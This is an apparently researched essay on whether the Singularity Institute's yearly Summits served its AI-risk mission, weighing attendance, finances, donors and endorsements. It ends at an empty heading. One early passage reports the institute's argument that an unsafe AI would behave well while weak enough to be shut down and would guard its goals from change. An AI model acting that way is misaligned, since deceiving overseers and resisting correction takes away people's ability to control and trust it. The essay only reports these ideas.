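# Did the Singularity Summits serve the Singularity Institute's AI risk mission?

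## The Singularity Institute, its mission and its conferences

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference on artificial intelligence and other future technologies that ran from 2006 to 2012. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, organised it. The institute's staff expected that people would one day build machines smarter than themselves, and feared that the result could be a catastrophe. The institute sold the Summit in December 2012 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Whether the conferences helped depends on the institute's aim, which it had reversed early in its life.

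### From faster AI to safer AI

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's history page, the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a 2001 notice to supporters, preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute described its long-term purpose as “to directly implement the Singularity”. It planned to do so by designing and teaching a “seed AI”, a program able to understand and improve itself.

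Yudkowsky later explained and criticized the reasoning behind the hurry in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Around 1997 he had argued roughly that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, no action is better than any other, so one may act as if there were a meaning. Humans have argued over what the meaning is without settling it, so finding it is probably a job for a superintelligence, and building one is therefore the right thing to do. He was not much troubled that the machine might wipe out humanity, because he assumed that any mind able to work out what is right would be bound to do it. Looking back, he thought his mistake was treating “should” as a force that acts on every sufficiently clever mind.

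The institute published a long technical document, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001, so its staff already knew that an AI's goals needed care. Yudkowsky still went ahead with his plans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates his real change of mind to late 2002, when he reexamined his old proposals and saw what they would have done. After that he held that nobody should build such a machine before knowing that it was safe.

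The institute was slow to update its official wording. US nonprofits state their purpose each year on a public tax return, Form 990, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the institute's entries. From 2000 to 2006 the stated purpose was to “create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence”. In 2007 the institute changed it to developing a safe, stable and self-modifying artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. From 2010 to 2012 the entry covered the theory of safe self-improving AI, the creation of a research community devoted to safe AI and, more generally, better odds that humanity would survive future technology. The institute's August 2011 strategic plan gives the mission as “To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.”

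These differences matter for judging a conference. A public event can help an organisation that wants a research community to exist by bringing scientists together, but it can help only indirectly if the organisation means to write the decisive program itself and needs programmers and money to pay them. When the first Summit opened in 2006, the purpose on the institute's tax form was still the narrow one. The 2011 wording is the fairest standard for the series as a whole, since it is broad enough to cover the earlier aims and the institute wrote it while the Summits were under way.

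### The danger as the institute saw it

The institute's argument begins with the intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He suggested that an AI beyond some threshold could improve its own design, that the improved version would find further improvements, and that the process would leave human abilities far behind. The institute set out its version around 2010 in an introductory paper, now MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each gain would speed up the process by making the AI better at finding the next one, but progress would slow as the easy gains ran out. The institute admitted that the balance is hard to estimate, but leaned towards a fast process. If software is what holds AI back, there may already be enough hardware to run many fast copies once someone solves the software problem. Human minds are also unlikely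 to be near the limit of intelligence, since they are only the first minds good enough to produce a technological civilisation. The institute declined to forecast a date, but argued that once an AI could do AI research as well as people, it might reach superintelligence before researchers and governments had safety measures ready.

The institute used "AI risk" to mean the danger that such a machine would do catastrophic harm to humanity. People need scarce resources such as energy to survive, and a powerful system pursuing almost any goal could find other uses for those resources, even without hating people or rebelling against them. The institute also argued that good early behaviour is poor evidence of safety, because an AI with unsafe goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak enough for people to shut it down. Several steps of the argument are open to doubt, including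 whether real systems would pursue goals so single-mindedly or gain so much power over the physical world. The institute thought the stakes were high enough to justify working on the problem despite such doubts.

Friendly AI was the institute's name for advanced AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while the AI rewrites itself, and for the research into how to build it. The institute hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, without guarantees about how its plans turn out. Similarly, an engineer can inspect a chess program and confirm that it is searching for winning positions, though nobody can prove that it will beat the world champion. The institute argued that an AI would protect most goals from change, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want to kill. The difficulty is choosing the right goals at the start.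 Human values are complicated, people cannot identify them by introspection, and they change, so an AI loaded with the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The institute therefore expected that the AI would have to learn human values from people.

Little of this work required a large audience. It was theoretical, close to mathematics and decision theory (the formal study of rational choice), and in 2011 the institute planned to look for recruits at programming contests and mathematical olympiads. It needed a few exceptionally able researchers, the money to employ them, and a public willing to take the subject seriously. A large conference might supply any of these, but only indirectly.

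### Seven Summits

Accounts of who started the Summit differ slightly. The institute's press release for the 2008 event named the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Tyler Emerson, who was the institute's executive director from 2004 to early 2009. MIRI's conference page, *Singularity Summit*, lists the organisation itself instead of Emerson, and some other accounts list Yudkowsky. These versions are easy to reconcile, since Emerson ran the institute and Yudkowsky was its leading thinker. Kurzweil's role matters most here because his idea of the Singularity differed from the one that worried the institute. He had published the best-selling *The Singularity Is Near* the year before the first Summit, and he used the word “Singularity” for a coming period of very rapid and, in his view, largely beneficial technological change.

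The dates below come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

| Year | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford University |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | San Francisco |
| 2008 | 25 October | San Jose |
| 2009 | 3–4 October | New York |
| 2010 | 14–15 August | San Francisco |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | San Francisco |

The first summit was a joint event with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, and *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006) announced one day of talks, free to the public. By August 2011 the institute was reporting about 1,000 attendees a year and coverage in *TIME*, *Scientific American*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*, among others. There is little evidence that the summits grew steadily from a small beginning. An events listing, Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), gave the hall about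 1,800 seats. That figure is capacity rather than attendance, and free tickets attract people who would not pay, but the first summit may well have been as large as the later ones. In 2008 the institute chose a theatre that it described as “intimate”. MIRI puts the usual audience at over 800, which is probably the safer number for the series.

A typical Summit had about 25 speakers over two days. The 2011 programme in New York mixed AI with other subjects. Kurzweil described the progress from early chatbots to machines that might pass for human in conversation. David Ferrucci spoke on Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Ken Jennings, one of the champions it beat, gave his account of the contest. Stephen Wolfram spoke on computation, Christof Koch on consciousness, the economist Tyler Cowen on economic stagnation, and Stephen Badylak on regenerative medicine.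 Other talks covered longevity and a Russian project to achieve immortality by 2045. Yudkowsky presented open problems in Friendly AI.

His is the only one of the 24 sessions on MIRI's list for that year with Friendly AI in its title. David Brin's talk, which asked why anybody should be bothered by people wanting to make gods, sounds as though it touched on the danger. In 2006 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, spoke on AI and existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In 2007 Yudkowsky had a talk on the challenge of Friendly AI, and Steve Omohundro analysed self-improving machines. None of the fifteen sessions for 2008 has a title about AI risk. Titles are a crude measure, because speakers stray from their topics and panels take up audience questions. Still, a visitor could sit through most of a Summit without attending a talk that the organisers had announced as being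 about the institute's central concern.

### What the institute said the Summit was for

The Summits' stated purpose changed as much as the institute's mission did. In 2006 the organisers wanted leading futurists to examine the implications of the Singularity, which they called a “radical and controversial scenario”. In 2008 the press release said the purpose was to “bring together and build a visionary community” that would further discussion and action on complex long-term issues. That statement refers to AI only by implication and not at all to its danger, although the event's subtitle included the word “Risk” and the release described the institute as studying both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI. Almost any forward-looking conference could have adopted the same statement, and a reader in 2008 could not have worked out from it what result would count as a failure.

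Around 2010, the institute's introduction to AI risk, which MIRI still hosts, gave the Summits a more specific purpose. It described them, alongside a programme of visiting fellowships, as a way to engage outside research talent, and the institute promised to extend them along with “similar academic networking”. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the most concrete account, saying that the Summit “spreads our core message, raises funds, and sometimes brings new top-level researchers” to problems related to AI. Although the institute had the strongest reason to praise the Summit as a recruiting tool, it claimed only occasional success.

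The plan divides the institute's work into three core strategies: solving open research problems in Friendly AI, mobilising people and money, and improving the organisation itself. The Summit is the first of nine items under the second strategy, ahead of LessWrong, the online community for the study of rationality that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. The reason given is that the Summit “is beginning to yield a profit” while carrying the message to more people. The plan attaches two commercial tasks to it, finding corporate sponsors and expanding abroad, perhaps to Australia, if such events could pay their way. Under the first strategy, the institute proposed to recruit researchers by visiting universities, cultivating professors and looking for talent at contests such as the Math Olympiad, but the plan does not list the Summit among these methods.

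The four priorities for 2011–2012 follow the same order of importance, with public-facing research first, then outreach and fundraising, then organisational effectiveness, and the Summit last. The institute did not say that it had ranked them, so the last place may mean little by itself. Its wording is stronger evidence. It called the rationality community, the readership around LessWrong, “a critical source of funding and talent”, and said nothing as strong about the Summit. With another $500,000 a year, the Singularity Institute proposed to hire two more researchers, run a summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and offer prizes for solved problems. The Summit appears only in the plan for level funding, as something that “can continue to grow without additional funds”. These passages describe a side business that the institute expected to pay for itself and to bring in some publicity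 and an occasional recruit.

Outsiders noticed that the Summit fitted the institute's mission only loosely. The institute intended to hand its rationality training to a separate organisation so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI. In the discussion under *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the LessWrong post that announced the plan, one reader asked why the same logic did not apply to the Summit. Another reader wrote that people who gave to the institute expected their money to go to AI research and related matters, including the summits. A reply on the institute's behalf conceded that it might spin off the Summit at some point, but gave priority to the training. The first reader answered that he did not object to keeping the Summit, but wanted the document to show how it fitted the narrower mission when rationality training did not. Nobody in the discussion explained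 this.

### What would count as serving the mission

The Summits are hard to judge partly because "success" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. Attendance, famous speakers and press articles are outputs of the event itself. A full hall shows that people wanted to come, but not that smarter-than-human AI is any likelier to benefit society, since a conference on ageing or robotics could have filled the same hall.

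Outcomes are changes in what the institute needed for its work, such as more money, people or research on AI risk, or more influential people taking the danger seriously. Outcomes are closer to the mission than outputs are, though money is still only a means. A dollar spent on the next conference did less for Friendly AI than a dollar that paid a researcher. An outcome can also count against the mission. Under the 2011 wording, the mission was for the creation of advanced AI to go well, so a conference that hastened AI without making it safer would have done harm.

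A good outcome that follows a Summit may not be a result of it. Suppose a software engineer reads the institute's website and decides to give it $5,000 at the end of the year. She then attends the Summit, likes it, and sends the $5,000 in December. The institute would record her as a new donor who had attended the Summit, but she would have given the same sum without it. The Summit's counterfactual effect on her donation, meaning the difference it made to how much she gave, is therefore zero. If she had planned to give $2,000 and raised it to $5,000 because of a talk, the effect would be $3,000.

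Lists of attendees can also omit people whom the Summits reached indirectly, such as those who watched a recording or heard about the institute from a friend who went. The institute also ran LessWrong, a summer intern programme and a visiting fellowship during the same years, and many supporters will have met it through more than one of these. So if someone attended a Summit and later helped the institute, that is weak evidence that the Summit led to the help. The evidence is stronger if the person had no earlier contact with the institute, says that the event changed his mind, or began helping through somebody he met there. The institute was not always careful on this point. In its 2011 plan it noted that the philosopher David Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller had spoken at Summits and had “gone on to produce important work” relevant to its mission, but this does not show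 whether the Summits contributed to that work.

The final consideration is opportunity cost, which is what the same staff time and money would have achieved in their best other use. Suppose the Summit persuaded the engineer to give an extra $3,000, but the staff who organised it could have raised $4,000 by spending those hours writing to past donors. The conference then had a real counterfactual effect but left the institute $1,000 worse off than it might have been. Opportunity cost is the hardest quantity to estimate, since nobody kept a record of the work that staff did not do. The plan's remark that the Summit could grow without additional funds also needs care here, because an event can cover its bills and still take up months of staff time that a very small organisation could have used for other work.

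## What the Summits cost and earned

In August 2011 the Singularity Institute described the Summit as beginning to yield a profit. That could refer to gross receipts from tickets and sponsors; the surplus after direct costs such as the hall, catering and speakers' travel; or the smaller surplus left after also deducting staff wages for time spent on the event.

Suppose a conference takes in $150,000 and has direct costs of $140,000, leaving a surplus of $10,000. If one employee on $50,000 a year spends six months organising it, the conference loses $15,000 once that $25,000 of pay is included. A charity that counted only direct costs could still honestly call it profitable.

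Donations need to be treated separately from ticket income, even when the conference may have prompted them. The institute's records did not keep the two neatly apart. The compiler of a list of its larger donors, published in 2011, said the work had meant going through thousands of PayPal records in which Summit payments were mixed with donations.

### The records

The most thorough attempt to work out the Summit's finances was *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong study of the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009. Its writer had no affiliation with the institute and had never given it money. The writer expected the Summit to be losing money, was surprised by what the returns showed, and finished the work intending to donate. The study is therefore sympathetic to the institute, but its writer seems to have been persuaded by the figures.

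*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page by the news organisation ProPublica, lists totals from the charity's Forms 990 from 2010 onward. These include income from "program services", which a charity earns from its own activities, such as selling tickets. According to the study, all of the institute's income of this kind up to 2009 came from the Summit. Most of the later income probably did too, since it fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, the first year after the sale.

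This heading does not match Summit income exactly. It would normally also include any fees from the rationality training the institute ran in 2011 and 2012, and it may leave out sponsors' payments, which often count as contributions on a Form 990. The totals also don't show what the Summit cost.

### Year by year

The table gives the best available figures. From 2010, the income column shows the whole programme-service entry. A dash means no figure was published.

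| Year | Direct cost | Income | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About $110,000 | No ticket income | The institute and sponsors paid for everything |
| 2007 | $101,577, or more than $110,000 | About $50,000 from tickets | Not a fundraising success |
| 2008 | More than in 2007 | Tickets, plus $2 from donors for each $1 | – |
| 2009 | More than in 2008 | Tickets and sponsorship | Roughly break-even |
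| 2010 | Perhaps $145,000 | $158,891 | Slight surplus |
| 2011 | – | $282,134, including about $100,000 from tickets | – |
| 2012 | – | $295,086 | – |

The first two Summits needed a subsidy. When Yudkowsky announced the 2008 event, he wrote that earlier ones had been “media successes” but not “fundraising successes”, and that the institute was therefore trying paid registration. A commenter replied that the 2006 Summit had cost $110,000, all of it from the institute and sponsors, and that the 2007 Summit had “undoubtedly cost more” and had raised only $50,000 through tickets.

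The study gives a different cost for 2007, $101,577, taken from that year's tax return. The two accounts may cover different expenses. The study notes that its figure is spread over several sections of the return, so it is hard to tell whether it includes any staff pay. The reply gives no figure for 2007, only the view that the Summit cost more than in 2006. On either account, ticket sales covered less than half of the cost. The shortfall was at least $50,000 before sponsorship, and nobody has reported how much the sponsors gave.

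Whether the 2007 Summit charged admission is also in dispute. According to the study, the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. Yudkowsky's announcement that registration would cost “actual money this year” can be read the same way. But the study also dates the first programme income to 2007 and attributes all of it to the Summit, which would have brought in none if it had been free and without sponsors. The $50,000 in ticket sales would explain that income, so the 2007 Summit probably did charge, and the study's remark about free admission is probably true only of 2006. The ticket price and the number of buyers remain unknown.

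In 2008 the institute added a matching scheme, in which two donors at a time would together give two dollars for every dollar of ticket sales. According to a first reply, the donors were Thiel and Brian Cartmell, but a second reply corrected this: Thiel was one of them, and Cartmell, for the moment, was not. A $100 ticket would bring in $300, but only $100 of it was income from the conference. The other $200 was a donation, which was new money only if the matching donors would otherwise have given less. Thiel had already given $125,000 in 2007, according to the study, so he hardly needed ticket sales as a reason to give.

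The same difficulty affects sponsorship. The 2008 press release named fifteen partners without saying what any of them paid. Some, such as the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and the Long Now Foundation, may have lent only their names or publicity. Two others were Clarium Capital, Thiel's investment firm, and Cartmell Holdings. If these firms paid, part of the sponsorship came from people who already supported the institute, and the Summit only gave them another way to do it. In 2008, for the only time between 2002 and 2009, the institute spent more than it received. The study attributes this to spending money left over from 2007, and it gives no separate result for the 2008 Summit.

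By 2009 the Summit's finances had improved. The study found that costs had risen every year but that registration and sponsorship had kept pace. Its first draft, based on the returns up to 2009, described the Summit as roughly breaking even. The institute's overall balance for 2009 doesn't help check this, because the institute also reported that a contractor stole $118,803 that year.

The finished study went further and reported that the 2010 Summit had produced a surplus. Its writer did not yet have the 2010 tax return and elsewhere attributed information about that year to conversations with the institute's people, so the claim about the surplus probably came from them too. The other evidence for a surplus also came from the institute. In a February 2011 interview, Jasen Murray and others from the institute told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the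 Summit was “(slightly) revenue-positive”. The plan of August 2011 was the institute's own. All three statements may therefore rest on one set of internal accounts that no outsider had checked.

In Karnofsky's notes, the interviewees put the institute's total expenses at around $500,000 a year. They also listed four salaries totalling $226,000 and a fellowship programme that cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Together these come to $406,000, leaving less than $100,000 for everything else. A Summit at 2006 or 2007 prices would have cost more than that, so the interviewees had probably left it out of the total on the grounds that it paid for itself.

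ProPublica lists the institute's actual expenses for 2010 as $644,669. If about $500,000 of that went to other things and the remaining $145,000 to the Summit, the Summit's income of $158,891 exceeded its cost by about $14,000, which fits the description "slightly" positive very well. The fit could easily be luck, because the interviewees were speaking in round numbers, which Karnofsky published as rough estimates. If other expenses were actually $480,000, the Summit lost about $6,000.

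Even the favourable figure of $14,000 is small. The institute's chief operating officer earned about $50,000 a year at the time, so $14,000 would have paid one such employee for between three and four months. If the staff together spent longer than that on the 2010 Summit, it lost money once their pay is counted. The study's conclusion that the benefits of the Summit were “effectively free” therefore depends on treating the organisers' time as free. Its writer recognised the weakness in the evidence and asked the institute to itemise its programme expenses in more detail so that donors could make better decisions.

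### Why $300,000 was not the profit of the 2011 Summit

The institute's best-known claim about Summit money came in December 2011, when it told supporters that the New York Summit that October had been a “huge success” and that “we raised over $300,000”. A third of this was a donation from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Another third came from others who donated during or immediately after the Summit, and the rest came from ticket sales.

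So about $200,000 of the total was gifts, which the Summit may or may not have prompted. That leaves about $100,000 from tickets, before the institute paid for the two-day event in New York. If that event cost only as much as the one-day Summit at Stanford in 2006, ticket sales fell about $10,000 short of covering it.

However, according to ProPublica, the institute's tax return shows programme income of $282,134 for 2011, nearly three times the ticket money in the December announcement. Sponsorship and fees for that summer's rationality camps could each explain some of the difference. The institute may also have meant its "third from ticket sales" as the amount left after expenses, in which case the Summit would have cost about $180,000 and made a surplus of about $100,000. The words don't ordinarily mean that, but $180,000 would be a reasonable cost for such an event.

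The answer therefore depends on how much of the programme income came from the Summit and how much the Summit cost, neither of which is known. The costs in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result changes with them.

| Assumed direct cost | Result if the Summit earned only $100,000 | Result if it earned all $282,134 |
|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | Loss of $10,000 | Surplus of $172,134 |
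| $200,000 | Loss of $100,000 | Surplus of $82,134 |
| $300,000 | Loss of $200,000 | Loss of $17,866 |

The institute's annual payroll was about $350,000 at the end of 2011, for seven staff. Before conference expenses, the $100,000 from tickets equalled about three and a half months of that payroll. The most favourable case in the table would have covered almost six months, and the middle case in the same column less than three. Even these comparisons overstate the Summit's financial contribution, because employees organised it and part of the payroll was therefore a cost of the event.

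The institute's overall results show no sign of a large profit from the Summit either. From 2010 to 2011 its programme income rose by about $123,000, while its total expenses rose by about $311,000 and its contributions fell by about $92,000. It ended 2011 with a deficit of $9,388. Other activities also grew that year, so the Summit may not have caused the extra spending. Still, the institute announced in December that it had about $500,000 in the bank and could “almost” get through the next year without adding research staff, a less secure position than a very profitable annual conference might have given it.

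### The last Summit under the institute

By 2012 the Summit had become expensive to attend. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gave the price of a two-day ticket as $635, which was about to rise. If all of that year's $295,086 in programme income had come from tickets at that price, about 465 would have been sold. The Summit usually drew more than 800 people, so unless attendance fell sharply, many must have paid much less or nothing. These would include speakers, journalists, volunteers and early buyers.

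According to the same newsletter, the institute had just completed a summer fundraising drive in which supporters gave $150,000 and other donors matched it, for a total of $300,000. The drive brought in about as much as a year of programme income, without the expense of hiring a hall or flying in speakers. Some of the matching money would presumably have reached the institute anyway, and some of the people who gave may have first heard of the institute at a Summit. Even so, the Summit was no longer an obviously better way to raise money than asking for donations directly.

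The changes in the institute's finances after it sold the Summit are consistent with either a loss or a surplus for the conference in 2012. Between 2012 and 2013, programme income fell by about $294,000 and total expenses fell by about $612,000. Listed salaries account for about $127,000 of the fall in expenses, which leaves about $485,000 in other spending. If all of that had been for the Summit, the conference would have been losing a lot of money. But the fall also includes the expenses of the institute's rationality training, which moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, at about the same time.

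### What the sale brought in

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Californian training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had acquired the Summit. Neither side gave a price in its announcement. The purchase also included the institute's name and web domain, so any payment covered more than the conference.

The payment may appear in ProPublica's totals under sales of assets, where the institute reported $332,324 for 2012 and $365,806 for 2013. The 2012 figure is the most likely match, because the sale took place that December and the institute had reported nothing for 2010 or 2011. Some of the 2013 figure may also belong to the sale if the buyer paid in instalments. But neither figure is labelled as the Summit sale, and the heading clearly covers other transactions, since the 2014 entry is a loss of $129,329. The price is more likely to appear in the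 full tax returns or the independent accountant's reviews for 2012 and 2013, which MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists.

If the $332,324 came from the sale, it was more than the Summit's gross income in any single year and probably far more than any annual surplus. The institute ended 2012 with a surplus of $319,847, and without that money it would have had a deficit of about $12,000. On this reading, the institute earned more from selling the Summits than from all its years of running them, at least if donations are excluded.

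The proceeds also had a clearer link to the mission than ordinary ticket income did. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) promised that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not support daily operations or other programmes. Ticket income had no such restriction and could have paid for the next Summit. However, the promise did not cover when the money would be spent. In 2013 MIRI took in $1,020,290 more than it spent, so little of the fund may have reached researchers in the first year.

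## Whether the Summits won the institute its donors

The institute was funded mainly by donations, so a Summit whose ticket sales didn't cover its costs could still have been worth holding if it brought in donors. The institute took this view when it counted gifts towards the $300,000 it said it had raised at the 2011 event.

A gift made at a Summit is easy to count, but the Summit may not have caused it, as with the software engineer's $5,000. Donors also may not have agreed with the institute. Someone can reject an organisation's views and still give generously because he likes its conference or hopes it will do something else he cares about. The institute needed people who agreed with it as well as donors, since its mission depended on others taking AI risk seriously.

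### Peter Thiel

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was giving to the institute before the first Summit in May 2006. Early that year he offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000. Attending a Summit therefore cannot have made him a donor, but he also helped start the conference, so he may have been discussing it and the matching offer at the same time.

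Thiel's part in the early Summits was closer to that of a host. Reason's interview with him, *'Technology Is at the Center'*, describes a party the interviewer attended at Thiel's San Francisco house in September 2007. The party launched the second Summit, and perhaps 100 people came. It could well have won over other rich guests, and 2007 was a good year for large gifts. *SIAI—An Examination* reports from the tax returns that Robert Zahra gave $123,000 that year and Brian Cartmell $75,000. With Thiel's $125,000, the three gave $323,000. But neither Zahra nor Cartmell is known to have met the institute through the Summit, which weakens these gifts as evidence that it brought in donors.

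The same writer noticed that donations began to rise steadily in 2006 and attributed the increase to new large donors. The first Summit took place that year, but Thiel also made his matching offer and the institute greatly expanded its fundraising, so the yearly totals cannot show how much each contributed.

Thiel's support grew while the Summits were running. In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, which was between a third and a half of the total and twice his 2007 gift. The Summits may have helped to keep him interested, since he had supported the event with matching money in 2008. His later stake in the AI company DeepMind brought the institute no donation.

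### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, the Estonian programmer whose large gift the institute counted in the 2011 total, had come to the institute by a route other than the Summit, and at least ten months earlier. He was the donor the institute could most easily have credited to the Summit.

Two accounts of Tallinn's early interest in the institute's ideas do not involve a Summit. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays and became convinced that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. He then emailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and agreeing that preparing for such AI was among humanity's most important tasks. Soon afterwards he flew to the Bay Area for other meetings, and they talked for four hours at a Panera Bread in Millbrae. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had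 also spent several days in the area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and had found nobody.

In the winter of 2010–11 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software company, offered to match all donations made by 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. Michael Anissimov of the institute announced the offer, and a supporter reposted it on LessWrong as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. Anissimov described Evans as a long-time donor and Tallinn as a more recent one. In a statement for the appeal, Tallinn said that humans would give up their place as the most intelligent species this century, and that there would be only one chance to get the transition right. He said he had found no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously as the institute did. He thus publicly endorsed the institute's central view well before the Summit at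 which he gave.

An earlier Summit may have had a small role in winning Tallinn's support. According to the Lifeboat Foundation (2012), a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, Tallinn gave his first Summit talk and became one of the institute's ten largest donors in 2010. The talk could have come before his first large gift. But conference speakers have usually dealt with the organisers already, and Tallinn's own explanations of his support begin with Yudkowsky's ideas.

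The 2011 Summit may still have affected the size or date of Tallinn's October gift. In a telephone call with Karnofsky that May, Tallinn said the institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, a transcript they edited together). Five months later he gave about $100,000, so something may have changed his mind. It could have been the Summit, or it could have been the strategic plan of August 2011, in which the institute explained how it would use an extra $500,000 a year. The plan addresses his point about funding much more directly than two days of talks on Watson, consciousness and longevity would have.

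In the same conversation, Tallinn called the Summit valuable as a venue for discussing and spreading the institute's ideas, but he said that tools for making AI safer were clearly worth more than awareness of the danger. The Summit may therefore have been one of his reasons for giving, though probably a minor one, and the institute would probably have received most of the $100,000 without it.

### The smaller donors of 2011

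The other gifts the institute counted in 2011 also came to about $100,000. It did not say how many people gave or how many had given before.

The Tallinn–Evans appeal shows how easily donors can change when they give. In the LessWrong comments, one donor regretted having made an annual donation a few days before the appeal, promised to make the 2011 donation before the January deadline, and later reported having done so. Another gave every month and added something extra whenever there was a match. Giving early made sense in these cases because the match doubled the gift, and the institute would have been right to count the money as received during the appeal. But the 2011 donation would probably have arrived later that year anyway, and some of the cheques people wrote at the Summit were presumably also gifts they would have made later without it.

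The appeal also suggests how much the institute could raise without a conference. When the total stood at $8,500, one donor estimated that gifts announced in the comments came to about $6,700, which would mean that LessWrong readers had given nearly four-fifths of the money. Another donor sent a cheque for $13,200. The estimate is rough and covers only the beginning of the appeal, and some of these readers had no doubt been to a Summit. Even so, the institute could reach them through a website it already ran, at almost no cost.

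The Summit may also have brought in some new money. According to the 2011 study of the institute's tax returns, the event's visibility "plants seeds" for later fundraising, and people who attend conferences gain at least as much from meeting one another as from the talks. Someone who becomes a supporter this way may give months later, and then nobody counts the gift as a result of the Summit. So the $100,000 leaves out some gifts that resulted from the Summit and includes others that didn't.

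If a quarter to a half of the smaller gifts were new, the 2011 Summit raised $25,000 to $50,000 that the institute would not otherwise have had. That share is a guess, but it seems fair because many in the audience were already supporters. The money would have paid the institute's chief operating officer for six months to a year.

Small donors can be worth more than the money they give. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a 2012 LessWrong post, a commenter with some experience of Wikimedia said that it sought small gifts partly to be less open to the influence of large donors, and that people who gave even a little came to feel like part of the team. The institute had good reason to want small donors, given its dependence on Thiel. The Summits were a natural place to find them, although the institute was also finding them through LessWrong.

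### Karnofsky's argument about endorsements

The Summit also brought the institute famous names, and in principle these could have reassured donors. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky explained why they did not reassure him. He accepted many of the institute's most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI threatened humanity's existence, but doubted that its particular work would help. Together with what he added in 2012, his argument about endorsements runs as follows:

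1. Someone who knows little about AI research cannot easily judge the institute's work directly, so he should pay attention to how better-informed people react to it.
2. The institute's claims have enormous implications. If it argued them well, it ought to be able to win impressive endorsements.
3. Many impressive people have a loose connection with the institute, for example as speakers at the Summit, but few explicitly endorse its mission or its ability to carry it out.
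4. The shortage of endorsements is therefore a reason to doubt the institute.

Karnofsky is surely right that speaking at a Summit is not an endorsement. Speakers could talk about Watson or economic stagnation without having an opinion on Friendly AI. The long list of speakers might impress a casual visitor, but few of them had said anything in the institute's favour, and a careful visitor could reasonably ask why.

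It is less clear that good arguments would have won endorsements. Experts may ignore a good argument because they have never heard it or because they would be embarrassed to be associated with it. Karnofsky partly allowed for this. He had seen few decisive answers to the institute's arguments, but thought this might be because the people best placed to work on the subject were ignoring it. Tallinn, who had talked to AI developers, later told him that they weren't necessarily aware of the issues. This explanation is weaker for the Summit's own speakers, who had at least met the organisers. If the institute had gained few open supporters after five years of inviting prominent scientists, either it was inviting people from the wrong fields or the conference was not very good at persuading them.

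The institute's staff answered that Karnofsky might not know about everyone who endorsed them. They named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest supporters. As a smaller sign of outside approval, they said Google had hired a friend of the community for its artificial general intelligence team. Karnofsky knew about Thiel but not Tallinn, and said a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

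This reply only partly met the objection. Tallinn did endorse the institute and had looked for counterarguments, but Karnofsky had asked about people better placed than he was to judge its case, and neither Tallinn nor Thiel was an AI researcher. Google's decision to hire someone was evidence of that person's ability, but not of Google's view of Friendly AI. Tallinn gave a better example when he spoke to Karnofsky in May. He said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead developer of general AI at Google, had told AI developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky. Looks had said this at a conference in Oxford, not at a Summit.

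Tallinn's endorsement was also limited. He told Karnofsky that he knew little of the institute's research output and that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem. As a programmer, he could vouch that its staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right questions.

Tallinn and Karnofsky then argued by email for several weeks. Karnofsky thought that the first very powerful AI might work like Google Maps, which recommends a route but does not drive the car, and that people could use it for good or ill without the institute's research on self-modifying machines. Tallinn replied that someone could easily connect the system to a simple program that acted on its recommendations, or ask it how to improve its own code, and that either step could bring back the original danger.

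Karnofsky still disagreed with the institute afterwards. In remarks reproduced in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he attributed his differences with Tallinn more to philosophy and intuitions about people's behaviour than to computer science. They differed, for instance, over how to act on low probabilities and how people would be likely to use an AI. This somewhat weakens his earlier argument, because if the disagreement lay mostly outside computer science, a famous computer scientist's endorsement should not have counted for so much. Even a Summit full of AI researchers who supported the institute would not have resolved the main points in dispute.

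### Whether Thiel and Kurzweil agreed

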